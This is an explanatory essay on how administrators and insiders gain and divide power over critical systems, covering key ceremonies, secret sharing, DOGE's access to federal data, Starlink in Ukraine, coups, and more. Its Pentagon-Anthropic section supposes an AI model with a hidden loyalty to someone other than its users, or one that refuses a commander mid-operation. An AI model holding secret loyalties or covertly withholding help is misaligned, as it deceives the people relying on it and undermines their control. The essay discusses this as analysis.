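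One likely reason is a lack of legitimacy. Emerson gives the example of a university dean who can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty accepts that a dean may ask for this. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. Similarly, the people most likely to defend Childs, his union representative and his assistant, both took the city's side over the passwords.

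Childs also had no organisation behind him. The tobacco monopoly's maintenance workers had colleagues in every workshop who shared an interest in keeping their methods secret. When administrators share access, a refusal works only if all of them join it, since any one of them can undo it. Childs had leverage because he had shut the other administrators out, but this also left him with nobody to join his refusal.

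Childs was also easy to prosecute, because a police inspector and other witnesses saw him refuse to hand over the passwords. By contrast, a maintenance worker who took all afternoon over a repair broke no law, and a foreman could hardly prove that the job needed only an hour. Employers can also remove their dependence on a worker once a crisis has exposed it. Crozier observed that change in a bureaucracy comes from the top and often strips away local privileges, as happened in San Francisco once the city had the passwords.

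Weber doubted that being indispensable was enough to give someone power. Slave economies depended on their slaves, he pointed out, but the slaves did not rule them. His account of officials suggests that advice is a more promising route to influence. An administrator needs no allies to tell a mayor that a surveillance system cannot exclude certain records, or that a reform would take three years to install, and commits no obvious crime by doing so. The mayor may have no way to check whether the advice is true.

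How easily an administrator can be prosecuted depends on whether the people who must do it need access that the administrator controls. Childs was connecting the police department to FiberWAN on the morning he lost his job, but the officers who came to his house three days later did not need his passwords to arrest him.

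## Which safeguards can divide an administrator's power?

San Francisco could have protected itself against Terry Childs's refusal to hand over the FiberWAN passwords by giving a second engineer full access, but that engineer could then also have copied or wrecked everything. Sharing access reduces the risk of a lockout, but it increases the risk of betrayal unless the people who share it have to act together.

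*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out two principles that still underlie most of the safeguards. Least privilege means that every user and program should have only the access the job requires. This limits the damage anyone can do and leaves fewer suspects if access is misused. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock. Different people or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The paper's examples were bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the right command.

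In "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder objected that nothing checked how the person at the top of a hierarchy of access lists used that position. A savings bank manager, by contrast, could pay out on a lost passbook only after advertising the loss in a newspaper.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) proposed attaching a rule, called a prescript, to each access list. An attempt to change the list would then trigger a log entry, a one-day delay, or a wait until a second person made the same change or a designated outsider sent a signal, such as a court order. The paper added that existing systems had hardly developed the idea.

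### How each safeguard works and fails

Temporary access extends least privilege by limiting how long an administrator holds elevated rights. An administrator who needs to repair the payroll server requests access to that server, gives a reason, and gets it for perhaps two hours. Someone who steals the administrator's password after that gets only an ordinary account. Requiring a reason is not enough by itself. In 2013 the NSA made many of its privileged users reapply with a justification, and the number of privileged users then rose. Two hours is also long enough to plant a hidden account or malicious code like Davis Lu's.

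Withdrawing access can fail too. Saltzer and Schroeder described a design that checked the access list once and kept a copy of the result for speed. Removing a name from the list had no effect on programs that were already running unless the system also cleared every copy. Joshua Schulte exploited a similar gap at the CIA more than forty years later, when his open session stayed active after his privileges were removed.

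Separate administrators for logs and backups make it harder for one person to do damage and hide it, or to delete a database along with its copies. By the clean source principle, this works for logs only if the log server does not share a login service or update server with the machines whose logs it stores. A separate backup administrator reduces the main administrator's power to withhold data, but also holds a copy of all of it and so becomes one more person who can disclose it. Logs reveal misuse only after the fact. Saltzer and Schroeder compared such records to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can open but not without leaving damage. They warned that this approach rarely suits computers, because a clever attacker can undo the traces.

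Under two-person control, a sensitive command runs only after a second authorised person approves it. This fails if the second person approves every request without checking it, or cannot judge the request, as Herbert Tong could not judge Childs's settings. It also fails if one person can log in as both. Snowden obtained several colleagues' credentials, which would have been enough to defeat a purely electronic two-person rule.

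An administrator with root access can copy a key stored as an ordinary file. A hardware security module (HSM) prevents this by keeping the key inside a sealed, tamper-resistant device that does the signing or decryption itself, so a dismissed administrator cannot take the key with them. An HSM can also destroy the key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the people who help guard the internet's root key. But an active HSM will sign anything in the right format, including a forgery. An organisation also needs backups in case the device breaks, and it must protect those too.

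The last of these safeguards is a sealed emergency account, whose password is kept in an envelope or a safe and not used in normal times. Breaking the seal leaves evidence. When Tong returned the envelope to Childs unopened, only Childs knew whether the passwords in it worked. An organisation has to test such an account regularly, reseal it, and make sure that the usual administrators cannot disable it.

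### Splitting a key

Two-person control always requires two people, but other schemes can require a different number. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a key among several holders so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it. The paper begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, each of the 462 possible groups of five must lack the key to a different lock, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

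Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks to divide a secret among several holders. Suppose the secret is the number 20 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The scheme draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 20 and rises by a randomly chosen 7 at each step. The line's heights at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 27, 34 and 41, and each holder gets one of them. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 20, but a single point fits a line through any starting value. A quorum of three needs a quadratic curve, which takes three points to determine, and each further holder required raises the degree by one. The real scheme does its arithmetic on remainders after division by a large prime, so every possible secret is equally likely to someone who has one share too few.

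His example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. If every executive has the signing key, fraud is easy, and if all of them must cooperate on every cheque, business stops. If each executive instead holds one share of the key and any three shares are enough to sign, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. The company could also give its president three shares, so that he could sign alone. When an executive leaves, it can draw a new curve through the same secret and issue new shares, which can't be combined with the old ones.

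Tompa and Woll proved in *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters* that the scheme is unsafe if a holder lies about a share. In the example above, the first holder could hand in 30 instead of 27. Combined with the second holder's 34, this gives the wrong secret, 26. The liar knows that the false share raised the answer by 6, so they can subtract 6 and be the only person with the true secret. Tompa and Woll also showed that a small change to the scheme prevents this.

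### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose each of the three people who run the imaginary hospital group's login service has a 1 percent chance of betraying the group in a given year and a 5 percent chance of being absent or refusing when needed. Suppose also that these events are independent. The figures are invented to illustrate how the choice of rule changes the risks.

| Rule | Chance of betrayal | Chance of lockout |
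|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 3% | 0.01% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All 3 | 0.0001% | 14% |

Suppose three administrators each have a 1 percent chance of being dishonest and a 5 percent chance of being unavailable, independently of one another. If any two of them must approve an action, a betrayal requires two of them to be dishonest, which has a probability of about 0.03 percent (3 × 0.01 × 0.01). A lockout requires two to be unavailable, which has a probability of about 0.7 percent. If all three must approve, a single absence causes a lockout, and the probability rises to about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³).

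Requiring two of three holders to act together makes both betrayal and lockout less likely than relying on a single holder, so it is a sensible default. Still, the best rule depends on how much harm each failure would do. On these figures, requiring all three makes sense only if a betrayal would do more than about 450 times as much harm as a lockout. Letting any one of the three act alone makes sense if a lockout would do more than about four times as much harm as a betrayal, as it might for a system that doctors need within minutes.

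When a system requires a quorum of k out of n people, any k of them can command it and any n − k + 1 can block it. Two people can do either under a two-of-three rule, and six can under a six-of-eleven rule. Shamir recommended choosing n = 2k − 1, as in both of these cases, because the organisation can then recover the key after losing almost half the shares, and a thief who steals almost half learns nothing about the key.

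### The key ceremony for the internet's root

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers that answer for .org, .jp and every other ending. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered an answer on the way, and the checks start from one key, the root key signing key. Someone who could use that key at will and intercept internet traffic could pass off false answers as genuine.

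An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the root key under the name IANA. The company Verisign holds a different key, which signs the root zone itself. The root key signs Verisign's keys, and nobody may hold a role in guarding both. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles for each use of the root key.

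| Barrier | Who must act |
|---|---|
| Safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness |
| Two safes | One of two controllers for each safe |
| Boxes holding the smart cards | Three of seven crypto officers |
| Rebuilding the key that locks the backups | Five of seven recovery key share holders |

People directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign cannot serve as officers or share holders. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers from 13 countries, seven for each of the two sites in Virginia and California. It also lists seven recovery share holders and 12 reserves.

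A month or two before a ceremony, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys it wants signed for the next quarter and sends it to IANA, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). On the day, the administrator and the witness open the safe room together, and the controllers open the safes. One safe holds a laptop and the HSMs that contain the root key, and the other holds deposit boxes. Each officer opens a box with a metal key brought from home, checks that the seals and serial numbers on the smart card's bag are intact, and takes out the card.

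Staff activate an HSM by inserting three cards, one after another. They check that the fingerprint of Verisign's file, a short code calculated from its contents, matches the one they expect. The HSM then signs the keys, and staff send the result to Verisign. The officers must stay while the HSM is active. Afterwards the equipment goes back into sealed bags and the safes. IANA broadcasts the event live and publishes the script, the logs and the camera footage.

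Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, and IANA publishes it in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). Security depends on the officers' metal keys and on the officers being watched, so a secret PIN would only be one more thing to forget. Holders of the recovery shares take them away, so the policy requires each holder to prove every year that they still have their share. If three of the seven shares were lost, the remaining four could not rebuild the key that encrypts the backups.

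In February 2020, a safe's lock failed during maintenance the day before a ceremony in California, and the ceremony was postponed, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). A locksmith needed two days to drill the safe open. One of the officers recalls in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that three of them could stay, exactly the minimum needed. The delay did no harm because Verisign already had valid signatures for the coming weeks. IANA's practice statement, *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020), puts this reserve at 33 days or more, even if the key is found to be lost on the day of a ceremony.

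### Where the sums mislead

ICANN's practice statement puts the chance of finding a group willing to misuse the key at less than one in a million, assuming that 5 percent of the trusted people are dishonest. At that rate, the chance that at least three of the seven officers at one site are dishonest is about 0.4 percent. Because the group also needs a dishonest controller for each safe, the chance falls to about one in 28,000. It also needs dishonest people in the other two posts, which lowers the chance to about one in 1.4 million if three people are eligible for each post, or one in 800,000 if four are. The claim is therefore roughly right, provided that few people can fill those posts and that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others'.

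The weaker assumption is that administrators act independently. Under the hospital's two-of-three rule, suppose half of each administrator's 1 percent chance of betrayal came from a shared boss whose improper order all three would obey. The chance of a joint betrayal would rise from 0.03 to about 0.5 percent, or 17 times as much, though each administrator would be as trustworthy as before. Friends, members of the same faction and people who fear the same police force pose a similar problem. However, a plotter who has to recruit strangers risks approaching an honest one who reports the plot, and these figures leave out that protection.

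Absences can also have a common cause. If each officer had an independent 5 percent chance of being absent, five of the seven would be missing about once in 166,000 ceremonies. In spring 2020 the pandemic stopped officers around the world from travelling. Kühne reported for RIPE Labs that four outside representatives handed over their credentials to IANA staff, who acted as their surrogates. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020), only seven people were in the facility, different staff members had kept the credentials, and the representatives took part by video. The staff signed nine months of keys instead of three to avoid meeting again that year.

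Before the ceremony, Myasoedov (2020) had objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. ICANN had a good reason to do it and did it in public, but the episode showed that staff could set aside the outsiders' part of the quorum. ICANN (2020) mentions that staff had previously drilled open the boxes of two officers who resigned. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) now tells staff to film the event and drill the boxes if officers cannot attend and signatures are about to expire.

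The physical minimum is therefore four insiders and a drill. On the same assumptions as before, the chance of finding four dishonest people for those posts is about one in 5,000 instead of one in 1.4 million. They would also have to deal with the cameras and the seismic sensors that, according to RIPE NCC (2020), monitor the safe holding the HSMs. If all seven officers refused to attend, they could delay ICANN but not stop it. The officers are more like witnesses with keys than people who share control, and they protect the public mainly because staff could hardly bypass them in secret.

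Holders also cannot easily tell what they are approving. A quorum protects the approval step, but somebody else prepares the file, the computer and the software. Shamir's cheque-signing machine has the same weakness, because it briefly puts the whole key together, and whoever built the machine could have made it keep a copy. To address this, IANA publishes the operating system of its signing laptop, along with the system's fingerprint, so that outsiders can examine it.

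Ordinary quorum software seldom gets this much scrutiny. In the hospital group, a program on the login servers might enforce the two-of-three rule. Any of the six update and backup staff could alter it to require one person instead of two. The chance that at least one of the six betrays the hospital group is about 6 percent, nearly 200 times the 0.03 percent in the table. The protection depends on the size of the smallest group that can control the system by any route, including repairs, updates and emergency procedures.

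### How far organisations apply these controls

The root key's guardians still follow their rules closely. IANA reissued its key management policy in October 2025, and *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) documents the latest signing, in Virginia on 12 November 2026, with footage from three cameras. A month earlier ICANN had switched to a new root key, which required years of preparation. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, the switch went as planned on 11 October, although ICANN was looking into reports that it had affected some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027.

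The rules still leave some shared dependencies. APNIC's 2025 account raises the concern that one government could keep foreign officers out, because both sites are in the United States. It suggests adding a site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore.

The federal contractor that dismissed the Akhter twins in 2025 was at the other extreme, since one forgotten account was enough to delete its clients' databases, evidently without a second person's approval. Two cases this far apart are little evidence of what a typical organisation does, but they suggest that owners do not always divide control of a system, even when it is important.

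Requiring several people to act together is easier for the root key partly because its guardians need the key only four times a year, so they can set aside an afternoon and fly people in. Forty hospital administrators may make hundreds of privileged changes a day, and if each one needed a second person, the staff would soon approve requests without reading them. Saltzer and Schroeder's prescripts avoided most of this burden because they applied to changes in who had access, not to everyday use. A hospital could likewise require a second person only for adding or removing an administrator, deleting a backup, or changing the software that enforces the rule.

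## What happens when political leaders or suppliers hold administrator powers?

Two-person rules, separate logs and temporary access protect an institution from its administrators only if their superiors want these controls enforced. In 2025 the White House sent its own staff into federal computer systems and told agencies to give them access quickly. A government can also lose control to a company that keeps running or updating a product after delivering it. Ukraine's army, for example, relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. The Pentagon quarrelled with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of its model, Claude.

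### How DOGE reached the Treasury's payment systems

President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Despite its name, it was a White House unit, and Elon Musk led it in practice until the end of May. According to Judge Jeannette Vargas's *Opinion and Order* (2025) for a federal court in New York, the executive order called for a DOGE team in every agency and required agency heads to give the unit "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

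The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service pays most of the government's bills. In the 2025 financial year it made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth more than $6 trillion, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). An employee at the agency that owes the money enters each payment in the Secure Payment System, and a second employee, the certifying officer, checks and approves it. Another program, the Payment Automation Manager, validates the approved file before the bureau sends it to the Federal Reserve.

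David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, was responsible for these payments. He announced his retirement on 31 January 2025 after a dispute with Musk's representatives over access to the payment systems, according to three unnamed people cited in the Daily Herald's *Senior U.S. official to exit after rift with Musk allies*. KVIA, also citing unnamed people, reported that Trump's officials had shown interest in stopping certain payments. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden cited press reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped push Lebryk out. In June 2025 Lebryk received a federal employee of the year award, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

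The bureau granted DOGE access to two payment systems on the day Lebryk announced he was leaving. The date comes from *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress.

The Treasury's DOGE team had two members. Thomas Krause joined as an unpaid consultant while remaining chief executive of a large software company. On 13 February he took over the duties of Lebryk's old post, which included overseeing the bureau, although by then a court order barred him from its payment records. Marko Elez, a software engineer who had worked at SpaceX and at Musk's social network X, started on 21 January and resigned on 6 February.

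The bureau's career staff listed insider threats among the risks. They allowed Krause only to look over the shoulder of an employee who had access. They gave Elez a monitored laptop, an account that was supposed to be read-only, and a separate copy of the source code, which he could change without affecting the live systems. Krause's arrangement left less evidence, though it sounds safer, because the logs do not link what he saw to him. The bureau therefore could not give GAO a full list of the systems he had looked at.

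### The mistaken permission

The bureau also gave Elez's account permission to change data in the Secure Payment System. According to GAO, comments on the access request alternated between "read-only" and "read/write", and the last entry before approval was "read/write". The system's administrator was confused about which level to grant and chose read/write. The account had this permission from 31 January until the bureau corrected it the next day. Elez did not receive login details until 5 February, and GAO found no changes to the data.

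Accounts of the error differ. Justice Department lawyers first insisted that Elez's access was strictly read-only, according to My Central Oregon's *Musk staffer 'mistakenly' given ability to edit Treasury Department payment system*. Vargas, working from officials' statements in February 2025, dated his access to this system to 5 February. GAO's dates are probably more reliable, because it had more than a year and could compare the account's logs with officials' recollections. The senators' letter says that a DOGE employee had improper access to payment systems "for over a year", but GAO's records show that the bureau removed Elez's access on the day he resigned, less than a week after granting it.

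For about a day, someone using the account could have altered payment amounts. The paying agency's two-person rule would have given limited protection, because someone who can edit the database can change a record after both people have approved it. Later checks might have caught a change, but the inspector general reported that records in the two payment programs already disagreed in places.

A smaller breach did happen on 30 January, when Elez emailed two DOGE colleagues at another agency a file listing payments to more than 350 named people by USAID, the US foreign aid agency. The file had a password, but he put the password in the same email. The bureau's leak-detection software mainly checked for messages going outside the government and did not stop this one. Staff found the email when they examined his laptop after he had left. They rated the disclosure as low risk because the list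 contained no addresses or Social Security numbers. On another occasion, the laptop's controls blocked a USB device that Elez tried to connect.

GAO found that the bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 controls it tested for the DOGE team. The inspector general called access controls "generally adequate" and found that staff had followed the procedures for 19 of 20 users of the main payment program. Both audits can be right, because GAO looked only at how the bureau handled the DOGE team. Staff gave Elez access before he had taken the security training or signed the rules of behaviour. They assumed he had signed because he had a bureau laptop, which employees normally receive only after signing. GAO did not report that anyone had ordered them to skip these steps. Staff were probably rushing to meet the demand for prompt access, which would explain most of the lapses.

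DOGE's most direct influence on payments required no editing rights. On 31 January the bureau and the DOGE team set up a process to flag incoming payments that might conflict with Trump's order to reconsider foreign aid. Career staff first searched for them by hand and shared the files with Elez, who later helped automate the search. The State Department released four flagged files on 7 February, and three days later it asked the bureau not to process another. This was power to command, exercised through the government's own hierarchy. Vargas declined to forbid the process, although she barred the DOGE team from seeing payment records.

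### Whose systems are they?

The government's defence began with the fact that the president is elected. The first court order in New York barred all political appointees from the Treasury's payment data. The government objected that this raised constitutional concerns if it covered the Treasury secretary, and the court changed the order to allow access for Senate-confirmed officials. If career staff could choose which of a president's appointees may see how public money moves, they would have a veto that voters had not given them. San Francisco's managers had the same complaint about Childs, who refused to give them the passwords because he thought they were unqualified.

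The administration also had practical reasons. Krause cited GAO's own reports on the government's failure to detect improper payments. DOGE argued that it needed Social Security Administration data to find fraud and mistaken payments, according to The Washington Times (2025).

This is a good argument against letting technicians overrule elected leaders, but it doesn't mean a leader may order whatever access they want. Officials get their authority over a database from the law, and the Privacy Act of 1974 limits how agencies may disclose personal records. An administrator who refuses an order that breaks the Act is upholding formal authority rather than usurping it. However, the administrator has to decide that day, while a court may take more than a year to rule on the order.

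Judges reached different answers on similar facts. Nineteen states sued over DOGE's access to Treasury data, and Vargas ruled for them in February 2025 because she thought the department had not properly protected their confidential bank details. In Washington, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused to block the same team in a case brought by unions. She found no direct evidence that the mistakes had led to improper disclosure outside the government, according to JURIST's *US judge declines to block DOGE team from Treasury data access*. In March 2026 she ruled for the government because the unions had not challenged a "final agency action", a completed decision that courts may review under the law the unions relied on, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions' Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026). The states' case ended that September. DOGE had been dissolved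 by then, and the judge found the claims about access moot because no live dispute remained, according to Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit*.

Judge Denise Cote ruled on 20 October 2026 that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had violated federal privacy law by giving DOGE access to federal employees' records, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE* (2026). The records covered tens of millions of past, present and would-be employees, and Cote found that OPM had no credible reason to share them. The government said the access was for modernisation, but Cote noted that earlier modernisation work had not needed personal data.

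DOGE's temporary organisation had expired in July, but Cote did not think this made the case moot, because Trump's order had also created a lasting White House unit that could do the same work. She had yet to decide on a remedy. The employees want the court to order the deletion of any data DOGE extracted. Such an order would be hard to enforce if nobody knows where all the copies are.

### What the Social Security case revealed later

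The longest dispute concerned the Social Security Administration, which holds personal records on most Americans. In spring 2025, Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland restricted DOGE's access to them. On 6 June the Supreme Court suspended her order during the appeal, with three justices dissenting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Gives DOGE Access to Social Security Data* (2025). KSL's *Supreme Court allows DOGE broad access to Social Security data* reported Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's objection that the majority had granted "unfettered data access" although the administration had not shown any need for it.

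In January 2026 the government corrected what it had told the courts. DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. One of them had also signed an agreement to share Social Security data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states, Government Executive (2026) reported. In a letter published by Democracy Forward (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers called the government's earlier statements "material misstatements".

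On 10 April 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2026), with 15 judges sitting, lifted Hollander's injunction despite the corrections. The majority accepted that giving DOGE personal data caused a real harm, similar to intruding on someone's private affairs, but thought the plaintiffs had not shown that irreparable harm was likely. It also called the government's admissions "alarming", according to a later order by the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2026). Judge Robert King, dissenting in part, thought the court should have considered the updated facts, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal*.

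Hollander then let the plaintiffs demand evidence on whether DOGE staff had defied her orders. The government asked her to withdraw this permission, arguing in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026) that the agency no longer had a DOGE team and that the lawsuit concerned the decision to grant access, not any misuse of it. She refused in June, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

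When the Supreme Court ruled in June 2025, it had only the government's original account of what DOGE staff had done. The corrections came seven months later. Judges could only weigh what the agency reported, and the agency had not kept track of the DOGE staff. Courts were the main check on a president's use of the systems, but they relied on people who answered to the president for accurate records.

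### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX controls the satellites that Starlink terminals connect to, and it decides where the terminals work. Ukraine began using the service soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and its army came to rely on it for communications, drones and aiming artillery.

In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a cut in Starlink coverage in late September 2022 in areas including parts of the Kherson region, while Ukraine was trying to retake territory in the south. Three people familiar with the order said he gave it to a senior engineer at SpaceX's offices in California. One of them said the engineer, Michael Nicolls, told colleagues, "We have to do this." Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to Reuters. A Ukrainian military official said troops lost their communications and failed to encircle Russian forces at the town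 of Beryslav. Ukraine still recaptured the town and the city of Kherson that November.

A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong. Musk had written in March 2025 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, however much he disagreed with policy there. The report relied on unnamed sources, and even if coverage was cut, it is hard to say how much that contributed to the failure at Beryslav, since attacks fail for many reasons. The episode is easy to confuse with another from the same year, when Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, a refusal he has acknowledged. The order Reuters described would have been more serious because it would have taken away a service that soldiers were already using.

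If the report is right, the leverage belonged to Musk, as the company's owner, and not to the engineers who deactivated the terminals. He could have found someone else to carry out the order, and none of the engineers had locked the others out as Childs had. Musk's leverage over Ukraine was considerable. An outage would have affected the country within minutes, and it had no other service of similar scale ready. It could hardly punish an American company whose terminals it needed everywhere else along the front.

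A contract can help with the last of these problems. In 2023 the Pentagon agreed to pay SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave a government with more bargaining power a legal claim on the company. But SpaceX still controlled the satellites and their software. If it breached the contract during an offensive, the dispute would be settled long after the offensive ended.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

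Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began because the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems.

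In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional because it punished Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Because the designations rest on different laws, one could stand even if the other is struck down.

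The government's argument resembles the clean source principle, with the supplier at the top of the chain of control. A company that trains a model decides what the model will refuse to do, and a later version may behave differently from the one the buyer tested. A model could even have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent master. Running the model on a military network that the company cannot reach prevents the company from changing it remotely, but does not remove what the company has already trained into it. A commander who planned an operation around a model could find during the operation that it would not help.

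The argument's weakness is that it applies to almost every supplier. Companies that sell the Pentagon operating systems, aircraft software or cloud storage can also influence their products through updates. The government therefore needs a reason to single out Anthropic, and it can cite Anthropic's conditions as evidence that the company might use its influence against the buyer's wishes. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a company planning sabotage would hardly announce its objections in advance, and that a buyer who knows the limits can plan around them or go elsewhere. Both points have some force, since stated conditions are fair evidence that a supplier may refuse a request but poor evidence of hidden sabotage.

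A designation also addresses only part of the risk. It removes one company's influence, but any replacement will have trained its own model too, and that model may be no easier to inspect. The Pentagon would reduce its dependence more by keeping at least two suppliers, testing each version before use, and deciding for itself when to install updates. Institutions use similar safeguards against their own administrators, and these would work whether or not the supplier had political objections.

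### Who needed whom

At the Treasury, the technicians served the president's appointees. Elez could see a great deal, but his power came from the people who had placed him there. The bureau ended his access on the day he resigned, and the officials above him could have quickly replaced him. Lebryk resisted those officials but did not stop them, because he too could be replaced and did not keep sole control of the systems.

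Ukraine and the Pentagon instead depended, to different degrees, on companies they did not command. The Pentagon could shut Anthropic out because it could buy AI models from competitors, and doing so could damage the company. In September 2022 Ukraine had no alternative supplier. The size of the state mattered less than how soon it could replace the supplier, and San Francisco's managers had faced the same question with Childs.

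Musk has held power over critical systems both through a political leader and as a supplier. His influence over US federal systems lasted only as long as the president wanted it, and he left the government in May 2025. After leaving, he still owned the company that Ukraine's army needed to stay online.

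## Who were the palace insiders, and why did rulers fear them?

A palace insider is someone whose closeness to a ruler, or control over the ruler's protection, gives them power beyond their formal rank. Many rulers have had insiders they could not easily dismiss, because those insiders guarded the palace or commanded the nearest troops.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

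| How they lost power | Dictators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders thus removed more than three times as many of these dictators as crowds and protest movements did. The count leaves out dictators who died in office or left by constitutional means, so it does not show that most dictators fall to insiders. The count also depends on what is classed as a coup. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral dissertation, compares two datasets. In one, coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015. The other lists 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024.

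Coups are uncommon in any given year. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, in more than 12,000 country-years. That is roughly one attempt per country every 25 years on average, although Bolivia had 23.

### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers need armed men to protect them from invaders and rebels, but a force strong enough to do that is also strong enough to overthrow them. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In the traditional view, the risk of a coup is greatest when an outside threat forces the ruler to build a strong army.

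McMahon and Slantchev (2015) object in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, the ruler chooses a general and gives him resources, the general stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is left in charge faces the outside threat. If both sides in a fight are equally competent, each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined resources.

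Suppose the general has 4 units of resources and the ruler's own defences have 1, so a coup succeeds 80 percent of the time. The general values ruling at 1 and his present position at 0.5, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by 0.1. If the outside threat has 1 unit, the army beats it 80 percent of the time. Loyalty is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to him and a coup 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.54, so he rebels. If the threat has 16 units, the army beats it only 20 percent of the time. Loyalty is worth 0.10 and a coup 0.06, so he stays loyal.

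In this model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always keep the general loyal by rewarding him and limiting his strength, though this sometimes weakens the army. Problems arise when the general knows more than the ruler. If the ruler expects a large threat and gives the general 4 units, he risks a coup if the general learns that the threat is small. Giving him only 1 unit is safe, because a coup then succeeds half the time and gains the general nothing. But if the threat turns out to be large, the army's chance of beating it falls from 20 to about 6 percent.

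The model assumes that a general who loses to the outside threat ends up with nothing. Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact. Guards can therefore betray a ruler either by staging a coup or by standing aside when others attack.

In the example, suppose the rebels would let the general keep a position worth 0.4. Fighting the large threat is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42 to him, and standing aside is worth 0.40. If the danger and effort of fighting outweigh that difference of 0.02, he does better to stay in barracks. Paine concludes that only radical movements, which threaten everyone in the regime's elite, make a competent army loyal. On this account, a strong enemy keeps a general loyal only if he expects to lose his own place if the enemy wins.

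The second kind of betrayal matters a great deal in modern revolutions. In *Endgames*, Bou Nassif proposes something close to an iron law, that no autocracy becomes a democracy while its armed forces remain united and loyal to the rulers. Rome's imperial guard committed both kinds of betrayal within about two months.

### The Praetorians in AD 193

The Praetorian Guard protected the emperor and had its own walled camp in Rome. *Roman History*, by the senator Cassius Dio (1927), and *History of the Roman Empire*, by Herodian (1961), describe what the Guard did in 193. Both men lived through the events of that year.

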